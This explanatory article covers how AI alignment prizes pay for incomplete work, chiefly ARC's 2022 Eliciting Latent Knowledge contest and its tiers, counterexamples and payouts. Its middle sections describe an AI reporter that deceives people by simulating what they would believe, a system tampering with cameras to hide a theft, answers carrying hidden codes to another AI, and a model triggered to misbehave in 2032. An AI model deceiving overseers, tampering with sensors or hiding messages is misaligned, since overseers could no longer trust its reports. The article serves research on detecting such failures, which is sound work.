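# Tiered and partial-credit payouts in AI alignment prizes that no entry fully solves

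## Why a prize for an unsolved problem pays for less than a solution

A research prize is money that a funder promises for research and pays only after somebody has done the work. Governments, firms and charities have offered such prizes for centuries. In the Longitude Act of 1714, for example, the British Parliament promised up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's east–west position at sea. More recently, several funders have offered prizes in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These prizes often concern unsolved problems, and a contest of a few months will probably end without a solution, so the organisers have to decide how much to pay for an incomplete answer.

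### Prizes and grants

Economists call a prize "pull" funding and a grant "push" funding. Pull funding rewards a successful result, while push funding subsidises the inputs to research, as Williams explains in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic literature. Prizes also shift risk from the funder to the researchers. A grant-maker who backs a person and a plan loses the money if the plan fails, whereas entrants who miss a prize's goal lose their time. Williams notes that, because prize money arrives at the end, academics may be able to finish the work only if another source covers their costs.

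The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* further divides prizes into inducement prizes, for goals that nobody has yet reached, and recognition prizes, such as the Nobels, for past achievements. An alignment prize can have features of both. Max Harms manages a fund for research on corrigibility, roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms promised at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in prizes. For the grants, Harms read over 100 applications asking for around $2.5 million and funded eight of them, for $132,000 in total, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. The prizes require no application. Harms looks for finished work and rewards what seems best, hoping that researchers will aim for later rounds. Harms's reasons for relying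 on prizes included that a judge can see quality more clearly in work that exists, and that a prize sometimes buys more research effort per dollar.

### Terms

Organisers use "prize", "award" and "mention" loosely, so it helps to fix some meanings, with a case for each.

- A *conceptual problem* is a research question for which no agreed test shows that an answer is correct. The "shutdown problem" is one: how to design a powerful AI system that will not resist people who try to turn it off.
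- A *solution-only prize* pays nothing unless the entrant fully solves the stated problem. The Wolfskehl prize, for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, was of this kind.
- *Partial credit* is payment for work that advances a problem without solving it. Minutes in the Cambridge Digital Library record that the commissioners in charge of the longitude reward gave John Harrison £2,500 for a watch that had not yet met the terms of the Act.
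- A *tier* is one of several payment levels, each with its own condition. The lowest in the Longitude Act was £10,000, for a method accurate to one degree.
- A *bar* is the least an entry must achieve to earn a given tier. In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a 2022 contest on getting a model to report truthfully what it knows (eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK), the nonprofit Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for any method that handled every counterexample it had published. A *counterexample* is a described situation in which a proposed method would fail.
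- The *top prize* is the largest sum a contest advertises, whether or not anyone receives it. AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests that took entries until May 2023, advertised up to $100,000.
- An *honorable mention* is a small or unpaid award for an entry that missed the bar for a prize. AI Alignment Awards gave five of them, at $1,000 each, among 118 entries.
- A *useful failure* is an unsuccessful attempt that teaches something, such as a new counterexample, an impossibility result or a documented dead end. An entrant in the ELK contest could earn money by proposing a method and then showing why every method of that type must break.
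- A *discretionary award* is one that the funder or judges settle by judgement, without a formula. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 of them while remarking that none of the past year's publications was a huge leap.

### Four payment rules

The simplest rule is to pay only for a solution. If every entry falls short, the funder keeps the money and either closes the contest or leaves it open. An open contest can last a long time, so the funder must be able to hold money in reserve. In a 1999 report, the National Academies warned that US agencies might struggle to hold on to unspent prize money for years, and suggested an endowment. Some prizes are never won. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap, rapid test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. Williams reports that no one claimed it, and that one analyst blamed the long list of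 requirements, including 99 percent accuracy at under 25 cents a test.

A funder can instead pay the best entries, whatever their quality. The National Academies report calls these best-entry contests and says they probably need more complex and subjective judging than contests with a defined goal. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) promised a total of $5,000 to between one and five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place. Entries had to contain novel ideas, but the organisers set no minimum level of progress, so the best eligible entry would win even if none made much progress.

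Under a bar rule, the funder pays every entry that reaches a stated minimum. The funder does not know in advance how many entries will qualify, so the total payout could range from nothing for a weak field to a large sum for a strong one. An early version of the AI Alignment Awards rules, which the organisers later replaced, offered at least $1,000 to every essay that scored 85 or more in a first round of judging, and capped those payments at $500,000.

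The remaining option is to pay in steps for rising quality. The Longitude Act offered £10,000 for a method accurate to 60 geographical miles, £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30 miles, according to the extract published by Royal Museums Greenwich. An inventor who missed the highest accuracy could still collect a smaller prize, but the schedule paid nothing for a method that missed the 60-mile step. The commissioners paid Harrison £2,500 under a separate power to reward an invention that fell short of the Act's test but that they thought useful to the public.

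A made-up contest shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a funder has $100,000, three people enter, and judges score each entry out of 100, where 100 is a full solution. In one version the entries score 45, 35 and 15, and in a weaker version they score 15, 10 and 5.

| Payment rule | Total paid for scores of 45, 35, 15 | Total paid for scores of 15, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for a score of 100 only | $0 | $0 |
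| $70,000 and $30,000 to the best two | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 to every entry at 30 or above | $40,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 at 30, $25,000 at 40, $100,000 at 100 | $35,000 | $0 |

The scores are the unrealistic part, because nobody can measure how far a proposal is from solving the shutdown problem. The longitude commissioners could send a watch to the West Indies and measure the error in miles, but a bar or a set of steps for a conceptual problem depends on somebody's opinion. Some funders say so openly. In FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs*, a 2026 contest with a pool of roughly $200,000, the size of an award depends on how much an entry "moves us", so awards are in effect paid in steps that aren't specified.

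### Why funders pay for incomplete work

One reason is that a contest that closes within months cannot wait for a problem that may take generations to solve. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was still unproved more than 160 years later. A solution-only prize can wait that long if it has no deadline. The AI Alignment Awards organisers told newcomers that they did not expect a full solution to either of their problems. If they had paid only for full solutions, most people would have had little financial reason to start.

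Even a correct solution to alignment might go unpaid, because nobody could certify it. Mathematics is in a much better position, because a machine can check a proof and mathematicians know what acceptance would look like. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced a proof of roughly 17 million lines of code, which two organisations endorsed the day after its release. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the result, is still cautious about paying. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a two-year wait.

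Alignment contests mostly lack both a conclusive test for a solution and a precise definition of the problem. ARC described its goal as a method for which it could not think of a counterexample, but failing to think of one is weak evidence that none exists. The AI Alignment Awards organisers wrote that many core alignment problems were not yet defined well enough for precise grading. Williams finds wide agreement that prizes suit basic research badly because a sponsor can rarely define the desired output in advance.

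Partial credit avoids some of this difficulty by replacing a question judges can't answer with a smaller one. A judge who cannot tell whether a method works in every case may be able to tell whether it works in the nine cases on a list. But without knowing what a solution looks like, the judge can't be sure that handling those nine cases brings anyone closer to one.

Funders also want to find and train people, and for some this seems to matter as much as the answers. AI Alignment Awards said its main target audience was people who had never done alignment research, and ARC wrote that a major purpose of its contest was to help people learn the problem well enough to contribute. The *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, run by a University of Cambridge group called Cambridge Digital Minds, is a contest on how AI systems treat one another and is open until May 2027. It offers three prizes, follow-on funding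 and a workshop for finalists, with the stated aim of bringing new voices into the field. For funders with this aim, a failed attempt is still useful evidence about its author. A newcomer who independently reaches an idea that experts have already rejected adds nothing to the field's knowledge, but may be a very good person to hire.

The last reason is to reduce wasted effort. Competitors for a single prize have an incentive to keep their findings to themselves, so several teams may work through the same steps. A commenter on the 2017 AI Alignment Prize noticed a small version of this problem: later entrants could learn from earlier ones, so anyone who wanted to win did best to hold an idea back until the deadline. The commenter suggested giving the earlier author credit whenever a later entry built on the work. Effort is wasted when teams all pursue the same lead, but Williams cites economists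 who think it useful to have several teams pursue different leads on an important problem.

### Delaney's case for intermediate prizes

To reduce this waste, Oscar Delaney's July 2026 essay *AI safety prizes* proposes paying for partial results and promising failures along the way, on condition that the winners share what they found. Much of the argument depends on this condition. If a funder pays for a partial result but publishes it only when the contest is over, every other entrant will already have repeated the work. The funder has to pay early enough for rivals to read the result and build on it.

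The proposal is part of Delaney's broader view that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, when a judge can easily verify a valid solution, and when publicity can add to the financial incentive. Delaney thinks research on verifying how data centres use their chips meets these conditions fairly well, because a sponsor can specify in technical detail what a device must do. Delaney thinks alignment does not, and is pessimistic that anyone can specify what a solution to it, or even to a narrow part of it, should look like.

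A funder could offer one enormous prize, perhaps billions of dollars, for "solving alignment", and release it when a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that the problem was solved. Delaney decides against this option because many incremental improvements will probably come first. A single payment at the end would leave the people who made those improvements with nothing. Delaney also points out that a potential innovator may be too poor or too risk-averse to work for years on the chance of a distant reward. Smaller, earlier payments would presumably help there too, although Delaney's remedy is to combine prizes with grants.

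The case against the single final prize seems sound as far as it goes. The case for intermediate prizes is thinner. If nobody can specify a solution to a narrow part of alignment, it is not obvious how a sponsor would specify a step towards one, and the fallback is a panel of experts. Delaney sees the trouble with panels: they take up scarce expert time, and entrants may learn to guess what the judges like to hear. More prizes mean more judging, so an intermediate scheme would have more of both problems. There is also some tension with another of Delaney's points, that a funder whose investments are growing fast does better to pay later, when AI systems may also help with the judging. Intermediate prizes give up part of that advantage. (A commenter replied that the advantage exists only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do.)

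In a review of prize research for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) concluded that a winner-takes-all scheme is likely better than several prizes within one contest, though they found little empirical evidence that prizes affect innovation at all. FLF also says it would rather make a few large awards than spread its pool. This conflicts with Delaney less than it appears to, because how many people a funder pays and how good an entry must be are separate choices. A winner-takes-all contest can give its whole prize to an incomplete answer.

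### Effort, credibility and known ideas

Argument alone cannot settle whether partial credit is a good use of a funder's money. The answer depends partly on whether modest, reachable payments draw more and better attempts than a single large one that almost nobody expects to win. Modest payments might bring in people who would otherwise not enter, but they might also encourage entrants to stop at the first idea that qualifies.

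Entrants may also distrust the funder. With a conceptual problem, the judges decide what counts as progress after they have seen the entries, and Williams mentions the worry that inventors will expect a prize committee's preferences to shift. Even if a funder follows the rules exactly, advertising $100,000 and paying a few thousand may make fewer people willing to enter next time.

The third is whether the money buys anything new. A judge can recognise a reworded old idea only if they already know it, and in a young field much of what people know is in blog posts and private conversations. ARC deliberately offered money for some ideas it had already considered. A funder who cares more about new knowledge than about finding new people needs to know how often partial credit goes to work that somebody had already done.

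## The rules and tiers of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

ARC's ELK contest opened in January 2022 with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entries had to address a problem that ARC had introduced a month earlier through a story about a diamond.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record next if the system took those actions. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

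A plan can look good on camera even though the diamond is gone. A robber might have swapped it for a fake, or the system might have tampered with the camera. The owner cannot understand the plan and sees a diamond on a pedestal either way. But the predictor could hardly forecast the doctored footage correctly unless its internal calculations somehow represented the tampering. That representation counts as knowledge of what happened, and it is *latent* because it does not appear in the footage.

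To access this knowledge, the designers add a second output to the model, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. They can train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened. They hope it will keep answering honestly in cases that people can't follow.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on the easy cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks through those points for the diamond and answers that it is in the robber's bag. A *human simulator* starts from the plan and the footage alone, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two differ only when the evidence would fool a person:

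| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber took it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber took it and hacked the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

In easy cases, like the first two rows, both reporters get the same score, so the training gives no reason to expect the honest one. If the people who label the cases make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces them. The third row is dangerous because, once the reporter gives reassuring answers about successful tampering, a search for plans that please people can lead the system to tamper.

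### Unsolved in the worst case

ARC works on the problem by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the situation is implausible. If that fails, the builder needs a new method.

In one of several rounds that Christiano and colleagues play, the builder asks a person to operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching, then trains the reporter on the operator's account of what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copied the observer would get some answers wrong. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks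 all 100. That reporter would answer correctly in training but still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

The builder next proposes AI assistants that teach people the missing physics. The breaker objects that assistants able to discover and explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power to train than the predictor did. ARC wanted a method that adds only a little to the computing power needed to train a model, since developers who skipped a method that added a lot could outcompete those who used it.

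ARC called ELK "unsolved in the worst case" because it could describe a failure of this sort for every method it had thought of. This is a much weaker claim than saying that every method would fail in practice, and ARC said such situations may or may not come up in real systems. The standard is deliberately harsh on the builder, who loses if even one failure is possible, however improbable. Christiano and colleagues give two main reasons for it. A method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another, and researchers can test ideas faster with simplified imaginary cases than with experiments.

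The rules also limit the breaker, who can count a failure as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. Borderline cases, where people might disagree about whether the answer was a mistake, don't count. These limits matter for a prize because they give outsiders some way to tell whether an objection is fair.

The problem has remained open since the contest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on a model's behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training will produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The undesirable outcome in their proof is essentially the human simulator. The theorem does not rule out methods that also look at a model's internal workings, which ARC had encouraged entrants to consider in 2022. ARC suspected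 that better training data would not be enough, and warned that it would hold proposals that only penalised bad behaviour to a higher bar. Researchers still frame new methods in terms of the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, describes training a model under many levels of oversight in the hope that it will then answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

### What each payment required

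ARC tied the lowest tier to the current state of the game between builder and breaker, as the following summary of ARC's rules shows.

| Prize | What the entry had to do | Did it have to be new to ARC? |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Handle every counterexample on ARC's list | No |
| Between $5,000 and $50,000 | Offer a promising idea that ARC had already considered, a novel counterexample, a clarification of the problem, or something else of interest | Not always |
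| $50,000 | Propose a method that seemed sufficiently promising or that took a new idea to break | Yes |

To meet the $5,000 bar, a method had to work in an imagined world with all nine listed features at once. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another. Several features concern the difficulty of honesty. For instance, translating the predictor's knowledge into human terms might be arbitrarily complicated, while simulating a person remains easy. In that case, rewarding the simplest reporter would not work, because the simplest reporter would be the dishonest one. Other features concern tampering. For example, the system might have disconnected the cameras from the world and replaced them with a convincing simulation, so that no later experiment could reveal a problem.

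A method could win $5,000 and still be wrong, because it only had to advance the game by one round, forcing the breaker to assume something new about the world. Someone still has to judge whether an assumption is new.

One family of entries shows how ARC separated prizes from honorable mentions. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, many people proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task. In the simple versions, a dishonest reporter could hide a code in its phrasing that the second AI would learn to read. ARC thought such codes are essentially always available, so it did not count them as a new assumption. It gave these entries only an honorable mention, a category that the January rules had not promised. Better versions restricted the possible answers and checked them for consistency. ARC could break those only by supposing that the reporter hid its code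 in plausible details nobody could check, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as an additional pessimistic assumption and awarded these versions prizes.

The boundary of the top tier is less clear. To earn $5,000, an entry had to be one that only a new counterexample could defeat, and it could earn $50,000 if defeating it took a new idea. ARC did not define the difference, but it gave one example in the comments on its contest post. A reader worried that checking whether several copies of a model give consistent answers might fail, because a clever model could leave hints for the other copies in its surroundings. An ARC researcher replied that entrants did not have to handle this kind of failure, and that a proposal with no other known counterexample would "definitely" get $50,000. So, at least in principle, an entry could win the top prize without fully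 solving the problem.

The rules also allowed prizes for proposals that failed. ARC generally wanted proposals precise enough that it could see how to implement them, but it accepted a vague one if the entrant also supplied a new counterexample to it. A novel counterexample could itself qualify an entry for an intermediate prize, so an entrant could gain by explaining exactly why the method broke. If a contest pays only for methods in which the judges find no flaw, an entrant who finds one has a financial reason to hide it.

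### The rising bar

If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC reserved the right to describe the idea in a public comment, credit its source and post a counterexample. Every later entry then had to handle that counterexample as well as those on the original list. An idea that would have won $5,000 might therefore win nothing if it was submitted after the counterexample was posted.

The rule kept ARC from paying repeatedly for the same idea and gave entrants a reason to submit early. The commenter on the 2017 AI Alignment Prize had noticed the opposite incentive, to hold ideas back until the deadline. However, the rule also meant that an entrant who needed six weeks to develop a difficult idea ran a greater risk of someone else submitting it first than one who sent in a first thought, and the contest was already short. ARC had initially said that it might close even earlier. After a reader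 said that this uncertainty made them hesitant to start, ARC committed to accepting entries until 10 February, and then extended the deadline to 15 February.

The rule covered only some duplication. Two people who sent the same idea before ARC posted a counterexample could both be eligible for payment. ARC also asked entrants to keep their proposals private until the deadline, so they were unlikely to find out what others had tried. Privacy stops people from copying each other's entries, but they can still repeat each other's work unknowingly. ARC's public comments could provide some of the early sharing that Delaney's proposal relies on, but only for ideas that several people had already had, and only if ARC chose to post them.

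### Several entries from one person

ARC accepted any number of proposals from one entrant but did not pay a separate prize for each. It promised to pay at least what the entrant's best proposal would have earned alone, and warned that it might not pay much more.

Paying each entrant only for their best entry discourages people from splitting one idea into several entries or sending in many small variations. It also encourages people who already have a winning entry to try more ambitious ideas. Suppose somebody has an entry worth $5,000 and can pursue one more idea. A safe idea is certain to be worth $5,000, while a risky one has a 10% chance of being worth $50,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. If ARC paid for every entry separately, either idea would add $5,000 on average. If it pays only for the best entry, the safe idea adds nothing, and the risky one adds an average of $4,500, which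 is 10% of the $45,000 difference. The strength of this incentive depends on whether entrants believed that anybody would receive $50,000.

The rule does little to limit the number of weak entries, since authors lose nothing if an extra proposal fails. ARC had to spend time reviewing these entries.

### Feedback before the deadline

Entrants could email ARC a rough outline and get a short verdict. ARC listed possible replies, ranging from "This qualifies," through a request to address a particular issue, to "This definitely doesn't qualify."

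This removes much of the risk for a newcomer. The original report is long and technical, and a person could easily spend weeks on an idea that a listed counterexample already defeats. A quick rejection prevents that, and a reply that explains the unresolved issue gives the person something to work on. The feedback may also have weakened the incentive to keep going. An entrant who hears that an outline qualifies can expect $5,000 for writing it up, and would do more only for the higher tiers or out of interest.

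Giving personal feedback also takes a lot of time for a small organisation. ARC warned that it might not have time to respond if it received too many entries. During the contest, one of its researchers wrote that Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, had been handling all the reviews.

### Discretion and its limits

ARC told entrants that prizes were ultimately at its discretion and that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise". Some discretion was unavoidable because one condition for an intermediate prize was that a proposal be "interesting in other ways". This discretion let ARC pay for contributions it had not foreseen, but it also meant that entrants could not be sure what their finished work would earn.

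Using the builder and breaker game as a payment rule raises a more specific difficulty. In ordinary research, the builder can dispute a counterexample and the two sides can argue until one gives way. In the contest, ARC both came up with the counterexamples and judged whether each one required a new assumption, which determined whether the builder got paid. ARC later acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It apologised for any mistakes but said it did not have time to correct them.

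The published list of counterexamples restrained ARC somewhat, because a rejected entrant could ask which one applied. One reader publicly asked this about two outlines that ARC had turned down. The first would have rewarded the AI for thinking in concepts that people recognise. The report's authors replied that an existing counterexample covered it. The best predictor might use concepts completely alien to people, so a developer who insisted on familiar ones could end up with a worse model than a competitor's. The public reply let readers examine this reasoning and disagree with it. ARC also ruled out one conflict of interest. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* explains that Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, submitted proposals but was ineligible for a prize.

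### Prizes for earlier proposals

Alongside the contest, ARC gave retroactive prizes to four people who had proposed approaches to ELK: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. Three of these prizes were below the contest's $5,000 minimum, which ARC evidently did not apply to earlier work.

Payments like these show that the money is real before anyone has to rely on the promise. They also reassure people that they can still be paid for an idea they published before a contest existed. One recipient replied that the award made them want to try harder.

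The same proposals made the contest harder for everyone else, because ARC added the relevant counterexamples to its list, and entrants had more objections to overcome than in the original report. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had discussed ideas from Dalrymple, Kumar and Maxwell, among others. One hope was that hidden tampering would begin with the same steps as obvious tampering, so that people could recognise it by the resemblance. ARC answered with an AI that first installs a device to cut the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one action would then prevent the tampering altogether, leaving no obvious version to compare with the hidden one. The contest's list included a general form of this objection, that the two kinds of tampering might have nothing in common that a person could understand.

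### Paying people to learn the problem

ARC openly wanted to draw people into its research as well as collect answers. In *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the ELK report, it invited questions "no matter how basic or confused", hoped that readers would come to understand the research well enough to start doing it themselves, and mentioned that it was hiring. The contest had the same purpose. ARC again invited "dumb" questions and said it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it.

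The tiers fit this purpose fairly well. To qualify for $5,000, a person had to understand the two reporters, follow the existing counterexamples and find a method that overcame all of them. That is good evidence of competence, even if ARC had already thought of the same method. Novelty was strictly required only for $50,000. ARC believed it had explored just a small fraction of the possible methods, so it had some reason to expect that people who learned the problem would find new ones.

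The $5,000 bar excluded methods already in the report, because the report included a counterexample to each one. It did not exclude ideas that ARC had considered privately but never written about, unless a published counterexample happened to break them. An entrant could not look up such an idea and could spend weeks reaching it independently. ARC was willing to pay in that case too.

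## What the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize paid for

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK contest and paid out $274,000. In March 2022 it announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, but no $50,000 prize.

### Where the money went

| Result | Number | Share of proposals | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 32 | 16% | $250,000 |
| Honorable mention | 24 | 12% | $24,000 |
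| Neither | 141 | 72% | $0 |

ARC therefore rewarded about 28% of proposals. The shares are approximate because ARC sometimes gave one person a single prize for several proposals. Leaving out the honorable mentions, ARC spent $250,000 on 32 prizes, which would have been enough for five top prizes. The mean prize was about $7,800, much closer to the $5,000 minimum than to the $50,000 top prize. Paying the minimum for all 32 would have taken $160,000, and ARC spent the other $90,000 because it judged that some entries deserved more.

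In a separate first round for entries that arrived before 14 January, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. Sam Marks won $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an anonymous entrant called P won $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova won $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. ARC counted eight winners but listed only these seven. Holden Karnofsky, the ineligible board member, would have received $15,000.

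Early entrants won more on average than later ones. ARC paid about $2,300 in prizes per proposal in January and about $1,100 per proposal after that, assuming its final total includes the first round, as ARC's wording suggests. Perhaps the people who entered quickly already had good ideas. The rising bar may also have hurt later entrants, or ARC may have become stricter, though it never said which way its standards had shifted between the two halves of the contest.

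### Drawing the line between a mention and a prize

ARC's explanations of its decisions show how it applied the test for a prize, overcoming every listed counterexample, to real proposals.

Some entrants wanted to reward a reporter for varied answers. A hacked camera changes a direct translator's answer but not a human simulator's, so answers that vary with the predictor's internal state seem to be a sign of honesty.

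A dishonest reporter can produce this variety too. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations a person would think possible given the footage. Its answers then vary from case to case for reasons unrelated to the truth. If simulating a person is much easier than translating honestly, simulating a person with some added randomness is also easier. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this type got an honorable mention.

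One popular idea was to reward the reporter for helping a second AI. This seemed to avoid the problem, since random answers are not much use to anyone. In the most common version, the second AI reads the answers and tries to guess the predictor's *activations*, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. An honest description of the scene should help with this. Answers picked at random should be very hard to decode, at least for a second AI with limited computing power.

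The simple versions earned only a mention, because the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing. If it can phrase each answer in two equivalent ways, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "there is a diamond on the pedestal", twenty answers can carry 20 bits of information while still telling people what they expect to hear. That is enough to single out one of about a million possible states. The reporter can also encode information in its yes-or-no answers to questions that people are unsure about.

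The versions that won prizes closed both channels by restricting the answers and checking them for consistency. If the reporter's answer is that a robber came in through the roof, for example, its answers about the roof, the alarm and the robber's route must agree. Sending a message now requires finding a whole believable story that also encodes it, which might take an impractical amount of computing power.

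ARC could break these versions only by also assuming that some details, such as events on the dark side of the moon, could still vary. A developer could avoid asking irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details uncertain, including whether anyone tampered.

ARC found it harder to judge proposals that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. A human simulator needs what the camera saw, while a direct translator needs the earlier calculations about what caused the picture. Several entrants hoped to exploit this difference by penalising a reporter for using too many activations. In one version, the reporter selects which activations to read each time it answers a question. If an honest answer takes 50 activations, covering the diamond, the robber and the camera's wiring, but working out what a person would believe takes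 only ten, the penalty favours the dishonest answer.

The original ELK report contained a counterexample with the same structure, aimed at a slightly different penalty. ARC wrote that the two were "not technically the same" and that it was "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries should get a prize. Most of these entries had other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to break, so ARC rarely had to decide. It gave no rule for an entry that had only the basic idea, though $5,000 or more could depend on whether ARC treated the two counterexamples as the same.

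Another group of entries earned only mentions, and here ARC did not say which listed counterexample applied. These entries proposed detecting a human simulator by looking inside the reporter for information about people. ARC objected that training could produce a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but conceals how it works. One entrant replied that existing methods of scrambling take absurd amounts of computing power even for tiny programs. An ARC researcher answered that, in theory, scrambling multiplies the computing power needed by a fixed factor, so a dishonest reporter that was simple enough to begin with could still need less than an honest one. The entrant's objection is fair as a point about what would happen in practice, but ARC was asking for a method that worked in the worst case.

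### A $20,000 idea that failed

Marks won one of the largest prizes, and ARC's list of winners links Marks to only one idea, that an honest reporter should not change its answer abruptly when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then steal the diamond. Suppose the screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. The camera catches the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the footage looks normal.

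Nearly the same thing happens in the room on the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers. A human simulator's answer changes from the diamond being gone on the ninth attempt to it being safe on the tenth. A developer could try to catch the human simulator by penalising sudden jumps like this.

The penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's activations have changed. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" would barely alter the list but greatly change what it describes. An honest reporter would then have to make abrupt jumps, and a human simulator might make fewer. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation does not obviously help, because small differences in the world can quickly become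 large ones. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of a small change that avoided these problems.

ARC paid $20,000 for a method it could break. The rules allowed this, but ARC did not explain why the idea was worth four times the minimum prize.

ARC was not sure that its counterexample to one group of prizewinning entries worked. These entries compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it, in the hope of keeping the information needed for honest answers and discarding the information needed to guess a person's beliefs. ARC described a dishonest way to do the compression, but the most straightforward version would require going through every possible world. ARC also acknowledged that the entries' approach did seem to make dishonest reporting harder. Entries like these may work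 better in practice than the label "broken" suggests.

### Many people had the same ideas

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and found some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to it. But it concluded that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

The list of winners shows the same pattern, since more than half of its entries are variations on one idea. The list groups winners by type of proposal and has 29 entries, counting each person or team once for every group they appear in. Sixteen are for proposals that rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI, six are for proposals that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read, and seven are spread over four other ideas. The list is incomplete, and an ARC researcher said that the organisation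 had been inconsistent about listing people more than once.

ARC did not say how much of the $250,000 went to ideas that were new to it. The published record therefore cannot show what a new idea cost, or how much ARC spent on rediscoveries. (Whether a funder should want to pay for rediscoveries is a separate question.)

David Dalrymple won a $5,000 retroactive prize and suggested giving 25% of it, or $1,250, to Viteri for an earlier comment. Dalrymple believed that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had done so. In a comment on ARC's first-round results, Dalrymple estimated that the idea would have been about half as likely without Viteri's comment. Dalrymple divided the prize using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays people their average contribution over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri comes first, the comment alone produces nothing, and if Viteri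 comes second, it raises the chance of the idea from a half to one, so the average contribution is a quarter. This method depends on the winner being honest about where an idea came from.

Sorting so many similar proposals into groups also led to at least one dispute. One prizewinner had received only a mention for another proposal, which reversed the reporter's task. A model would learn to generate the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer. To answer a new question, the developer would try every possible answer and keep the one that made the actual internal state most likely. An ARC researcher said ARC had grouped the proposal with reporters that were useful to a second AI. The entrant argued that hidden codes could not defeat it, because inventing a code would not help a model match the real distribution of internal states.

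The researcher admitted they might have misunderstood the proposal, and agreed that it seemed more promising than the versions that hidden codes could break. They then sketched another counterexample, similar to one in the original report, and the entrant later withdrew an attempt to rebut it. It was still unclear whether the entry had deserved a prize. ARC had said that it would not correct mistakes, and had warned entrants that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of an idea's value.

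### The winners since 2022

At least two of the first-round winners now have prominent roles in alignment research. Hilton is ARC's vice-president of research and helped organise its 2026 contest. In 2025, Hilton presented research on estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in random tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Marks is the last-named author of a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic on reading a language model's internal states.

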